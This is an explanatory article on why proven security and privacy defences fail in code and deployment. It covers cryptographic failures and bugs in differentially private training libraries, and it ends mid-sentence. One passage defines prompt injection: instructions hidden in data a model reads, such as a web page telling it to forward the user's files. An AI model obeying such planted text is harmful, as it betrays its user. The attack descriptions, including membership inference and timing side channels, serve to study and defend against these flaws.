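# Implementation failures in AI security: why sound defences break in code and deployment

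## How a sound security design fails in its implementation

AI security is the protection of AI models, their data and the software around them against people who want to steal, corrupt or misuse them. Researchers have published many defences, some with a mathematical proof that they work. But operators run these defences as code, on particular machines and with particular settings, and a fault in any of these can remove the protection even though the proof is correct. Cryptographers met the same problem decades earlier, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from cryptography and security engineering.

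A threat model states what an attacker can see and change, and what the attacker wants. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers build one by asking who might want to abuse the system, what those people can do, how they would do it and how great the overall risk is. A guarantee is the property that a defence's designers claim it has against every attacker within the threat model; they claim nothing about attackers outside it. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, such as where a file from an unknown sender enters a company's server.

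### Three kinds of flaw

A defence can be wrong in its design, its code or the way people set it up. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993), a survey of how banks lose money to fraud, includes an example of each from the cash machines of the 1980s and early 1990s.

A design flaw is an error in a defence's specification, so code that follows the specification correctly will reproduce it. One large British bank encrypted each customer's PIN and stored the result on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number beside it, so a thief could write a victim's account number onto his own card and draw the victim's money with his own PIN. The repair, which VISA recommended, was to change the design by combining the account number with the PIN before encryption.

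An implementation flaw is a difference between the specified defence and the code written to carry it out. At one small institution, a simple programming error gave every customer the same PIN. Nobody noticed for some time, because strict handling rules allowed employees to see only their own PIN letters.

A configuration flaw occurs when correct code runs with settings or in an environment that voids its guarantee. Programmers at another bank never set up master keys for their encryption software. Instead, they pointed it at an area of memory that holds only zeros when the machine starts. The live and test systems could then share the same keys. Technicians found they could work out customers' PINs on the test equipment, and some of them sold this service to local criminals.

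The distinction matters because these flaws are found and fixed in different ways. A patch fixes an implementation flaw but not a design flaw. A reviewer who reads the whole specification and all the source code can still miss a configuration flaw, because it shows only in the running system. The categories sometimes overlap. When a library ships with an unsafe default, its author has made a design error, and a programmer who keeps the default has a configuration flaw.

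Adversarial examples and prompt injection are weaknesses of the model itself, not implementation flaws. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives the wrong answer. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that a language model reads and then follows, such as a sentence in a web page telling the model to forward the user's files. Software that runs the trained model exactly as specified will reproduce both weaknesses, and Evtimov and colleagues trace adversarial examples to fundamental flaws in deep neural networks. They also examined deployed products with millions of users and found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not remove these vulnerabilities.

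### Privacy and robustness as formulas

Some defences for AI systems carry guarantees precise enough to write down, which makes it possible to say exactly when the code breaks them.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. Let $M$ be a randomised computation, such as the training of a model, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

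$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1; with ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. δ is a small allowance for cases where this limit is exceeded. Programs usually meet the condition by adding random noise. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain illness. One record changes the count by at most 1. This maximum change is called the sensitivity, and noise with a spread of about 1/ε is enough to mask it. If the programmer has misjudged the sensitivity, or the noise is less random than it looks, the inequality is false even though the published number looks ordinary.

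Certified robustness is a proof that no change to an input within a stated distance alters the model's answer. For a classifier $g$, an input $x$ and a radius $R$, it means that for every altered input $x'$

$$\|x'-x\| \le R \;\Rightarrow\; g(x') = g(x).$$

For a photograph, the distance is commonly the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The certificate covers one input and one radius. A slight rotation that a person would hardly notice can fall far outside that radius.

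### From the theorem to the running system

Randomised smoothing, a widely used way to obtain robustness certificates, works only if many separate things go right. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes the method and its dependence on random numbers.

The theorem concerns a classifier that adds Gaussian noise (random values that follow the bell curve) with standard deviation σ to an input and returns the answer that an underlying model gives most often. If the most frequent answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the certified radius is

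$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 it falls to about 0.64, so a modest error in the estimate of $p_A$ can nearly double the protection on paper. The proof requires valid bounds on the probabilities and noise that is exactly Gaussian.

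No one can compute those probabilities exactly for a large neural network, so an algorithm estimates them. It draws a small batch of noisy copies to find the most frequent answer, then a much larger batch to count how often that answer appears. From the count it calculates a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with high confidence. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 draws. Because the bound is estimated from samples, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and the stated chance is correct only if the draws are independent and Gaussian.

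The code then has to run the algorithm in finite-precision arithmetic. A programmer who includes the small batch in the large one, or rescales the picture after adding the noise, still gets a number that looks like a radius. The code also relies on a library for its noise. NumPy, a standard numerical library for Python, uses a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm that expands a starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random. Another routine then converts these evenly spread numbers into ones that follow a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues changed one bit in every 64 inside this generator. This made the robustness estimates wrong by a factor of up to 81, and the randomness tests that NIST, the US standards institute, recommends did not detect the change when run with default parameters.

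Two copies of a random number generator with the same seed produce the same sequence, so fresh randomness has to come from outside the library, ultimately from physical events such as keystroke timing or tiny fluctuations of current in the processor. The distribution of these readings can depend on conditions the designer can't control, and a device may fail without the program detecting it.

Configuration affects the whole chain. The operator chooses σ, the number of draws, whether to fix the seed so that runs are repeatable, and who can access the model and how. Evtimov and colleagues argue that most relevant attackers of deployed systems cannot make tiny changes to a model's input, but are not restricted to tiny changes either. A valid certificate for small pixel changes does not protect against an attacker who holds a different object in front of the camera.

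### What cryptography learned

Cryptographers had strong ciphers long before AI researchers had certificates, and the failures of cryptographic systems are now unusually well documented. Anderson complained that aviation investigators publish the causes of crashes while governments and banks hid the causes of their security failures, so designers of secure systems kept repeating old mistakes. His survey found that designers had worked from the wrong threat model, preparing for skilled technical attacks when most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures. Of the more technical weaknesses he listed, only two had led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as implementation failures. He gathered his evidence from former bank employees, criminals, victims' statements and the literature while advising plaintiffs who were suing the banks. His cases are not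 a random sample, but later counts support the same conclusion.

The best-known case of a broken random number generator began in September 2006, when the maintainers of Debian, a Linux distribution, modified their copy of the encryption library OpenSSL to silence warnings from a memory-checking tool. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that the function that should have mixed unpredictable bytes into the generator now mixed in only the number of those bytes. This left the process ID, a small number the operating system gives each running program, as the seed. According to the Debian Wiki, there were then only 32,767 possible random streams for each type of machine, few enough for an attacker to compute the possible keys in advance.

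Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, announced the repair on 13 May 2008 and urged users to replace every key that the faulty versions had generated, because patching the software does not fix weak keys already in use. Many were slow to do so. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with vulnerable certificates. Of the hosts vulnerable at the start, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, still found keys from the faulty generator in 855 of 355,055 records used for signing email. *Factoring RSA Keys with Many Zeros* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that his collection of public keys also led to the discovery of a different weakness, long runs of zeros at regular intervals, in certificates belonging to several large organisations.

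Apple's "goto fail" error of 2014 was caused by one duplicated line. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the code, which verifies the signature that proves a website's identity. After each step, the program jumps to its exit if that step failed. The duplicated jump had no condition, so whenever the earlier steps succeeded, the program skipped the signature check and returned "no error". For over a year, anyone able to intercept the traffic between an Apple device and a website could impersonate the site. A compiler warning about code that can never run could have exposed the line.

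To measure how common different kinds of failure are, researchers use the list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures maintained by the organisation MITRE. Each entry, a CVE, is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability. Lazar and colleagues classified 269 entries from January 2011 to May 2014 that were labelled "Cryptographic Issues". They found 17% of the errors in cryptographic libraries and 83% in applications, which typically misused a library or left out encryption altogether. Among the 223 application errors, 79 exposed data that the program had failed to encrypt, 42 came from inadequate checks of a server's certificate and 25 from secret keys written into the program. Poor randomness accounts for 25 of the 269 entries. The mathematics was at fault mainly where programmers had kept using weak or obsolete algorithms, which accounts for 37 entries.

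That label leaves out non-cryptographic errors in cryptographic libraries, such as Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL flaw in which a missing length check let attackers read a server's private memory. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) instead examined 312 vulnerabilities of every kind, from eight libraries between 2010 and 2020. Of those with a recorded type, 27.2% were cryptographic errors and 37.2% were memory-handling errors. Among 201 vulnerabilities in three of the libraries, the median stayed exploitable for 4.18 years, which is a lower bound because many users install patches late. Across four versions of OpenSSL, each thousand lines of added code introduced about one known vulnerability. BoringSSL, Google's reduced copy of OpenSSL, removed 70% of the code but only 24 of the 59 vulnerabilities (41%) later found in OpenSSL.

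These counts depend on how fully vulnerabilities are reported as well as on how secure the code is. OpenSSL has 153 entries in the sample and BoringSSL has one, but Blessing and colleagues confirmed that BoringSSL had substantially more vulnerabilities than its official count. The broad pattern nonetheless holds in a different sample. *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024) extends the study to all widely used libraries and attributes 27.5% of vulnerabilities to cryptographic design and implementation. In libraries written in C and C++, memory errors caused or worsened 48.4% of vulnerabilities. *Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), by an analyst at Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, describes much the same pattern in recent security advisories, where the mathematics was sound but the code skipped a check.

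### The practices that followed

Security engineers developed working habits in response to such failures. Evtimov and colleagues found some basic security measures hard to apply to machine learning, but the following habits are standard advice for conventional software.

- Use published algorithms. Anderson describes a network that merely added a constant to each block of data. It ran for five years without protest from more than forty member banks, whose auditors had presumably read the specification. Publication puts an algorithm before people who know how to attack it.
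- Take the code from a vetted library. One repair then reaches every program that uses it, as does one mistake, which is why a small library with few features is preferable to a large one.
- Give programmers interfaces that are hard to misuse. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) analysed 936 open-source Java applications and found that 88.10% failed to use cryptographic interfaces securely, though not every misuse is exploitable. Lazar and colleagues point to Keyczar, a library whose encryption interface has just two functions, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. The library chooses the cipher and the key length, and it keeps secret keys out of the program's code.
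- Check the code against test vectors, which are published inputs with their correct outputs. They catch only what they cover. Many consist of English letters and digits, and for that reason missed a bug in implementations of the Blowfish cipher that mishandled other characters. Variants of this bug appeared in 1996, 2011 and 2012. Nor does a valid signature expose a program like Apple's, which accepts invalid ones too.
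- Have someone independent validate the product, and the way people will run it. Anderson objected that government certification schemes took error-free implementation and operation for granted, and so approved products that most buyers lacked the skill to install safely.
- Ship secure defaults, settings that are safe when the user changes nothing. Lazar and colleagues cite a finding that 65% of Android applications with cryptography used the default mode of the AES cipher, which is insecure.
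- Apply least privilege: each person and each program gets only the access that its task requires. Banks bought tamper-resistant computers for this purpose, so that their own programmers would see keys and PINs only in encrypted form. They also required two employees to act together when handling unissued cards and PINs. When a manager at one bank abolished that rule to cut costs, Anderson reports, losses rose tenfold.

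## Differentially private training whose code departs from its proof

Neural networks can memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker with the finished model can sometimes recover them. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, is the standard way to train a network with a proven limit on this leakage. Abadi and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2016, and open-source libraries such as TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy and Meta's Opacus implement it. Programmers have repeatedly written versions that depart from the proof. These mistakes are hard to notice because the program still trains a working model, which is usually more accurate when the program adds too little noise.

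### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and works out a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which to move the parameters to reduce the error on that example. The program then moves the parameters along the average gradient. DP-SGD limits how far any single example can pull this average, and adds noise to hide the pull that remains. If θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$ and $m$ for the number that turns a sum into an average, one step is

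$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{m}\left(\sum_{i\in B}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + G\right),\qquad G\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I).$$

The proof makes an assumption at each point of this calculation.

1. Sample a batch $B$. The proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each of the $N$ records enters the batch independently with probability $q$. An attacker then doesn't know which steps used a given record, and this uncertainty lowers ε.
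2. Clip each gradient. The program shrinks any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$. The proof assumes that it does this to each example separately, before combining them.
3. Sum the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one record now changes the sum by at most $C$, which is the sensitivity. If neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of a record instead, the sum can change by $2C$.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ$C$ to every coordinate. The proof assumes true Gaussian noise, scaled to the true sensitivity. Rounding errors and predictable random number generators also break this assumption, and later sections take them up.
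5. Normalise, by dividing by $m$. The proof assumes that $m$ is the same number whether or not a particular person's record is in the dataset.

A separate routine, the privacy accountant, takes $q$, σ, δ and the number of steps, adds up the privacy loss from each step, and reports ε. It does not check the training code, so it reports the same ε whether or not the code meets these five assumptions.

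### Testing a claimed ε with an attack

A privacy audit tests the reported ε by experiment. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals passing through each layer instead of each example's final gradient. Its developers had released code that trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this beat the state of the art by a factor of 30.

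The auditors trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one extra image, a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They then guessed whether each model had trained on that image. Because a model's loss, a measure of its error, is usually lower on examples from its training set, they guessed "yes" whenever the loss on the extra image was below 2.64. This gave 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives.

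The bound on ε follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let $D$ be MNIST, $D'$ be MNIST with the extra image, and $S$ the set of models for which the guess is "yes". The true positive rate (TPR) is then the probability that training on $D'$ produces a model in $S$, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same probability for $D$. The definition holds for every set of outputs, including this one, so

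$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

The observed rates would give an ε of about 3.34, but they depend partly on chance. An attack that happened to score one true positive and no false positives would appear to prove an infinite ε. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are confidence limits for a proportion. These put the true positive rate above 4,491 per 100,000 and the false positive rate below 274 per 100,000, with a chance of error under 10⁻¹⁰. The bound becomes

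$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.04491-0.00001}{0.00274} \approx \ln 16.39 \approx 2.796 ,$$

hence ε is above 2.79, more than ten times the claim. If ε really were 0.21, an attack with 274 false positives per 100,000 could reach at most 339 true positives.

This result is trustworthy because the auditors were careful. They chose the image from 25 candidates and tuned the threshold on preliminary models, then discarded those models so that the selection could not inflate the final count. They also trained far more models than they needed. A thousand would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, and training them would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

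An audit like this can refute a claimed ε but cannot confirm one, because the guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attack, while the audit tries one pair and one attack. If this image had not exposed the leak, another might have. For the same reason, 2.79 is only a lower bound on the faulty code's true ε, which may be much higher.

### A sensitivity divided by the batch size

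The attack showed that the guarantee was false but not why, so Tramèr and colleagues went through the code and found the mistake in the sensitivity.

The program used a standard loss that averages over the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\mathcal{L}_i .$$

Because of this average, the error signal backpropagated for each example is already divided by $|B|$. The code clipped this reduced signal to a length of at most $C_2$ and the layer's input to at most $C_1$, so one example could contribute as much as $C_1C_2$ to the gradient of the batch. But the programmers divided by the batch size a second time and set the sensitivity to $C_1C_2/|B|$, which would have been right only if the code had clipped before dividing.

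In the audited configuration, $C_1$ was 1, $C_2$ was 0.01 and each batch held 4,096 images. The sensitivity should have been 0.01, but the code used about 0.0000024. Because noise is proportional to sensitivity, the noise was 4,096 times too small.

A one-line test would have caught the error. If one example can change the batch gradient by at most $s$, then a batch of |$B$| examples cannot produce a gradient longer than |$B$| × $s$. The original code fails this test but passes once the sensitivity is corrected. The method's developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier privacy implementations with very similar mistakes. They recommend describing published algorithms in terms of what happens to each example, because a description of whole-batch operations leaves the order of clipping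 and averaging unclear.

### Shuffled batches and Poisson accounting

A program can compute the sensitivity correctly and still report the wrong ε because of how it forms its batches. Training software usually shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, but most privacy accountants assume Poisson sampling, under which the batch size varies from step to step.

The mismatch goes back to the 2016 paper, in which Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled the data for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Shuffling makes engineering sense because Google's AI chips require inputs of a fixed shape, some software recompiles the program whenever the batch size changes, and picking records at random is slow when the dataset doesn't fit in memory. Opacus is unusual in offering Poisson sampling. TensorFlow Privacy includes a reminder that the ε it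 calculates assumes Poisson sampling.

In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated how much the difference between Poisson sampling and shuffling matters for one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96, while shuffling gives an ε above 10.994. This raises the limit on how much one record can change the probability of an outcome from a factor of about 7 to about 60,000. Shuffling hardly helps here, since taking batches in a fixed order gives an ε of about 10.997. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, both values of ε are small but the ratio between them is larger, with Poisson sampling below 0.031 and shuffling above 0.26.

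The extra leakage comes from the other people's records. When every batch has the same size and every record appears exactly once, a batch full of known records cannot contain the unknown one, so an attacker who knows the rest of the dataset can narrow down where the unknown record went. Under Poisson sampling, each record is included in a batch independently, so the attacker learns nothing about the unknown record's placement from where the others went.

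Chua and colleagues proved the gap with a constructed worst-case dataset and worst-case gradients, and a typical network may leak less. But differential privacy is a guarantee about the worst case, so lower typical leakage does not justify the reported number. The gap also reverses for large enough values of ε, where the allowance δ is smaller under shuffling than under Poisson sampling, so no simple correction factor converts one guarantee into the other. A developer has to sample in the way the accountant assumes or use an analysis written for shuffled batches.

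### Locating a bug by replaying the noise

Training hundreds of thousands of models is impractical for a large system, and a developer cannot tell from a failed audit which line to fix. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents Re:cord-play, a test that needs less compute and inspects the program's internals while it runs.

A correct private algorithm handles personal data only through a few routines that add noise, such as one that adds Gaussian noise to a sum. Everything else should depend on public settings and on the noisy outputs. The test uses this separation:

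1. The developer runs the algorithm on a dataset $D$. At each call to a noise-adding routine, the tool records the input, the declared sensitivity, the output and the state of the random number generator.
2. The developer runs it again on a neighbouring dataset $D'$. This time each routine returns the output saved from the first run, and the tool restores the random number generator to its saved state.
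3. The tool compares the two runs. With the noise frozen, any difference in the sequence of calls or in a supposedly public value means that private data has leaked into the surrounding code. The inputs to the noise routines may differ, but only by as much as the declared sensitivity.

Suppose a function counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. On datasets of three and four records, the noise routine receives 6 and 8. These values differ by 2, so the tool reports a sensitivity error at that call. This check needs only two short runs and doesn't require anyone to design an attack.

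This version of the test assumes that the noise routines are correct. If a developer does not trust a routine, a second version runs it many times on the two recorded inputs and estimates its privacy loss statistically. This takes much less computation than rerunning the whole algorithm.

Cebere and colleagues report 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries, but their summary table marks only 12 faults, in eight of the libraries, and one of these does not weaken privacy. They reported the faults to the maintainers and set a 60-day embargo before publication.

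SmartNoise SDK, developed by Microsoft and the OpenDP project, had a bug in the function that computes a covariance matrix. The function limited extreme values and stored the result in a new variable, but then computed the covariance from the original data. The declared sensitivity, which sets the amount of noise, was correct only for the limited values. Because the function used the original data, one extreme record could change the result by any amount, and the noise would then be far too weak to hide it.

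A second fault appeared when developers moved working code to another package. JAM, an algorithm for producing synthetic data, chooses what to measure next by a score, the difference between two error terms. Replacing one record can change each term by 2 in opposite directions, so the score can change by 4. The original research code used 4 as the maximum change, but the version in the Private-PGM package used a smaller value. Reviewing the published algorithm, or even its first implementation, would not have revealed the fault.

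The synthetic data engine from the company MOSTLY AI undercounts the privacy loss for some numeric columns. It runs two private computations on these columns, one to estimate the range of the values and one to find values that are not rare. Each uses the full ε, but the engine counts only one, so the actual privacy loss is 2ε. The engine also checks the raw data to decide whether to run certain private computations, so an observer who sees which ones ran learns something about that data.

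Several other libraries had sensitivity errors or let private data influence supposedly public code.

| Library and algorithm | Fault |
|---|---|
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | The code uses only the lower bound of a feature to set the sensitivity. For a feature that runs from 0 to 100 it gets 0 instead of 10,000, and adds no noise. |
| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | The code reads the list of possible classes from the private labels, so the list reveals whether anyone has a rare label. |
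| Synthcity, PrivBayes | One combination of settings reduces the noise to zero. The code also uses a private score, without noise, to decide which branch to run. |
| dpmm, PrivBayes and AIM | If the user gives no range for a column, the code takes it from the private data, and one large value changes it. |

The fault in SmartNoise SQL leaves privacy intact. It is in the component that tracks how much of the privacy budget a series of queries has used, where a formula contains 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). For δ = 10⁻⁶, that term is a million instead of about 14. The result is so large that the software always falls back on a more conservative formula, which overstates the privacy loss, so users run out of budget sooner than they need to.

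The auditors found no violations in the parts they tested of JAX Privacy, Google's Differential Privacy library, PipelineDP, OpenDP and TensorFlow Privacy, but these libraries could still contain errors. In Google's library, for example, they tested only the clustering algorithm. They also stopped at the first bug in each faulty implementation, so those implementations may contain more. A reported violation indicates a real error in the structure of the code, but a clean result covers only the datasets and program paths that the developer tried. Testing can easily miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs.

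In a separate test, Cebere and colleagues gave libraries infinite values and NaN ("not a number"), the special value programs use for undefined results. Only Google's handled them correctly throughout. Comparisons with NaN generally come out false, so a NaN can slip past a check that is supposed to clip large values. Among the other libraries, some cases crashed or passed the NaN into the output, where it reveals something about the input.

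### Dividing by the size of a private dataset

The fault Cebere and colleagues found in Opacus is in the last part of the DP-SGD step, the division by $m$. Opacus calculates the expected batch size from the number of records in the dataset. If neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of a record, as is usually assumed with Poisson sampling, that number is itself private.

Dividing the noisy sum by a public constant $m$ does not affect privacy. If $m$ is 256, an attacker can multiply the published result by 256 and recover the noisy sum exactly, so both contain the same information. Chua and colleagues therefore leave the division out of their analysis and treat it as part of the step size.

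This argument fails when $m$ depends on the data. Suppose the program divides by the expected batch size, $Nq$. The noise in each coordinate of the published result then has standard deviation σ$C$/($Nq$) without the extra record and σ$C$/(($N$+1)$q$) with it. An attacker can use the spread of the noise to learn whether the record is present, even if the record's own gradient is zero.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that their guarantee for this form of DP-SGD weakens as the number of parameters grows, and vanishes in the limit, whereas the guarantee that accountants report does not depend on the number of parameters. In a single coordinate the change in spread is tiny, a factor of $N$/($N$+1). But a model update has one coordinate for each parameter, and each contains a fresh sample of noise with the same spread. A standard deviation estimated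 from $d$ samples has a relative error of about 1/√(2$d$), which is 0.44% for a network with 26,010 parameters and 0.06% for one with 1,485,217.

The 2016 algorithm divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, which depends on whether the record is in the dataset, but its analysis covers only the noisy sum. This is a design flaw if the size of the dataset is private. Some later variants divide by the actual size of each batch, which also depends on whether the record is present. These variants leak that information only when the record enters the batch, and the leak matters most when the sampling rate $q$ is large.

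To check whether the leak is real, Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods, using images from three standard datasets. They compared datasets of four and five records and ran 10,000 trials for each result. All four methods leaked more than the accountants' formula allows. Such small datasets favour the attacker, because going from four records to five changes the divisor by a quarter. The auditors chose them because their test requires too much computation on larger ones. They also had to reimplement three of the methods, because the papers describe dividing by the expected batch size, but the versions of Opacus used by the original code divided by something else.

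Recent 1.x releases of Opacus, up to 1.5.4, divide by the expected batch size rounded down to a whole number. The two groups draw different conclusions about how this affects large datasets. Cebere and colleagues say that the privacy loss shrinks as the dataset grows, and treat the fault as a violation for small datasets. Cebere had reported the problem to the Opacus developers more than two years earlier. According to Wang and colleagues, that report described a measured ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset, where the accountant gave about 1.2, and accurate accounting on large datasets.

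Wang and colleagues answer that the problem remains even with a large dataset, because the expected batch size is rounded down. When $q$ = 0.005, adding one record usually leaves the rounded number unchanged, and dividing by it is harmless. But going from 140,199 records to 140,200 moves the expected batch size from 700.995 to 701, so the divisor jumps from 700 to 701. This changes the spread of the noise by 0.14%, about 200 times more than it would without rounding. An attacker who could subtract the gradients and see only the noise could detect such a change in a single update of the larger network, and over several updates of the smaller one. Only about one dataset size in 200 is affected, but differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so one such pair is enough to break the claim.

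Much of the disagreement comes from what each side examined. Cebere measured outputs with few dimensions, where the spread of the noise is hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues considered models with up to 1.5 million parameters and picked a pair of datasets on either side of a rounding step. But they calculated their result for large datasets rather than measuring it, and they assumed an attacker who also learns which records went into each batch, which a real attacker would not normally know. They accept that a weaker bound of this kind shows only a possible violation, except when every batch contains every record and the attacker therefore learns nothing extra. So the ε that Opacus reports has no valid proof for these datasets, though no one has yet demonstrated an attack at that scale.

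Either case is easy to fix. Cebere and colleagues recommend that a library ask the user for the size of the dataset instead of reading it from the data. If the size is not public, the library can publish a noisy count and charge it to the privacy budget. Developers can also define neighbouring datasets by replacement, which makes the size public, provided that the sensitivity and the accounting follow the same definition. In Opacus 1.5.4, users can avoid the division by summing the gradients instead of averaging them, but averaging is the default, and its divisor depends on the private data.

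## Rounding errors in privacy and robustness guarantees

A program can follow a correct proof line by line and still lose the guarantee through rounding. Proofs about privacy and robustness use real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while computers mostly use floating-point numbers, a finite set of values with gaps between them. Numbers in the common 64-bit format, called doubles, have 1 bit for the sign, 11 for an exponent that sets the scale and 52 for the digits. There are as many doubles between 1 and 2 as between 1,024 and 2,048, so the gaps widen as the numbers grow. When the exact result of a calculation falls in a gap, the processor normally rounds it to the nearest double, or to the one whose last bit is 0 if two are equally near.

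Just above 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, neighbouring doubles are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives a number exactly halfway between two doubles, and the processor rounds it back down to 2⁵³. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, whereas adding 2 once works:

$$(2^{53}+1)+1 = 2^{53}, \qquad 2^{53}+(1+1) = 2^{53}+2 .$$

On a computer, unlike in exact arithmetic, the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. A graphics processor that splits a sum among many parallel units may not add the numbers in the order the programmer wrote them.

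### Outputs that only one dataset can produce

Laplace noise, a common choice for private statistics, is usually close to zero, and larger values rapidly become less likely. The textbook recipe takes the logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the sensitivity divided by ε and picks a random sign. With real numbers, every output is possible for every dataset. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that on a computer some outputs are impossible for some datasets. The random number generator produces only evenly spaced fractions, so their logarithms can produce only some of the possible double-precision values.

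Adding the noise to the true answer also leaks information. Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy total whose true value is 1,000 if one patient's bill is in the data and 0 otherwise. According to a rule in an OpenDP course exercise, any floating-point sum that starts from 1,000 is a multiple of 2⁻⁴⁴, whatever the noise. If the true total is 0, the output is the noise itself, which need not be such a multiple. Around 0.3, only one double in 1,024 is a multiple of 2⁻⁴⁴, so an output there will usually rule out a true total of 1,000 and reveal that the patient's bill is not in the data.

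Laplace noise is meant to give differential privacy with δ = 0. No value of ε satisfies that definition if an output has nonzero probability under one dataset and zero probability under its neighbour. Mironov found that all four general-purpose systems then publicly available were vulnerable, and that an attacker needed only a few queries.

Mironov's repair, the snapping mechanism, rounds the noisy answer to a coarse grid and clamps it between fixed upper and lower limits. Many neighbouring doubles round to the same grid point, which removes the low-order bits that distinguished the datasets. Mironov proved that this restores differential privacy under mild assumptions. The mechanism loses some accuracy and slightly increases ε, and the user has to choose the limits, as in the version in Diffprivlib, IBM's privacy library.

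DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which programs often generate by turning two random fractions into two Gaussian values. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who sees two noisy results can reverse this calculation. The attacker subtracts the answers that a candidate dataset would give from the noisy results, then works out which fractions would have produced the remaining noise. If the generator cannot produce those fractions, the attacker rules that dataset out.

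Jin and colleagues tested the attack on Opacus with a network of 26,010 parameters and batches of 64 handwritten digits. The attacker saw one noisy gradient and knew both candidate batches, which differed in a single image. When that image showed a different digit from the rest of the batch, which all showed the same one, the attacker identified the right batch up to 92.56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the image resembled the others, the attack did no better than guessing. Adding more noise made the attack stronger, because large noise values fall where floating-point numbers are sparse. The Opacus developers proposed a mitigation after the researchers reported the problem.

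Another repair is to avoid fractions and draw whole-number noise, as in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*. But the code published with that method has a side channel, because its running time leaks information about the noise. The program simulates coin tosses until the first success and uses the number of tosses to set the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer to generate. Google's library used a different method, a search that also ran longer for larger values. By timing a private sum computed with Google's library, Jin and colleagues identified which of two datasets had been used in 69.15% of trials at ε = 1, and in up to 99.65% at larger values of ε.

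This attack needs timings accurate to microseconds and works best on a single noise value, so it is poorly suited to attacking DP-SGD, which draws thousands of values at a time. A program can prevent the attack by making every draw take equally long, which added 10.5% to the running time in one test, or by generating the noise in advance.

### Sums that change by more than the proof allows

Even perfect noise is too weak if the program understates the sensitivity. The errors in the previous section came from faulty logic, but finite arithmetic can cause the same problem even when the formula is right. In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) studied how libraries add up records before adding noise. All the libraries they examined, including those from Google and IBM, scaled the noise to the sensitivity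 of an exact sum.

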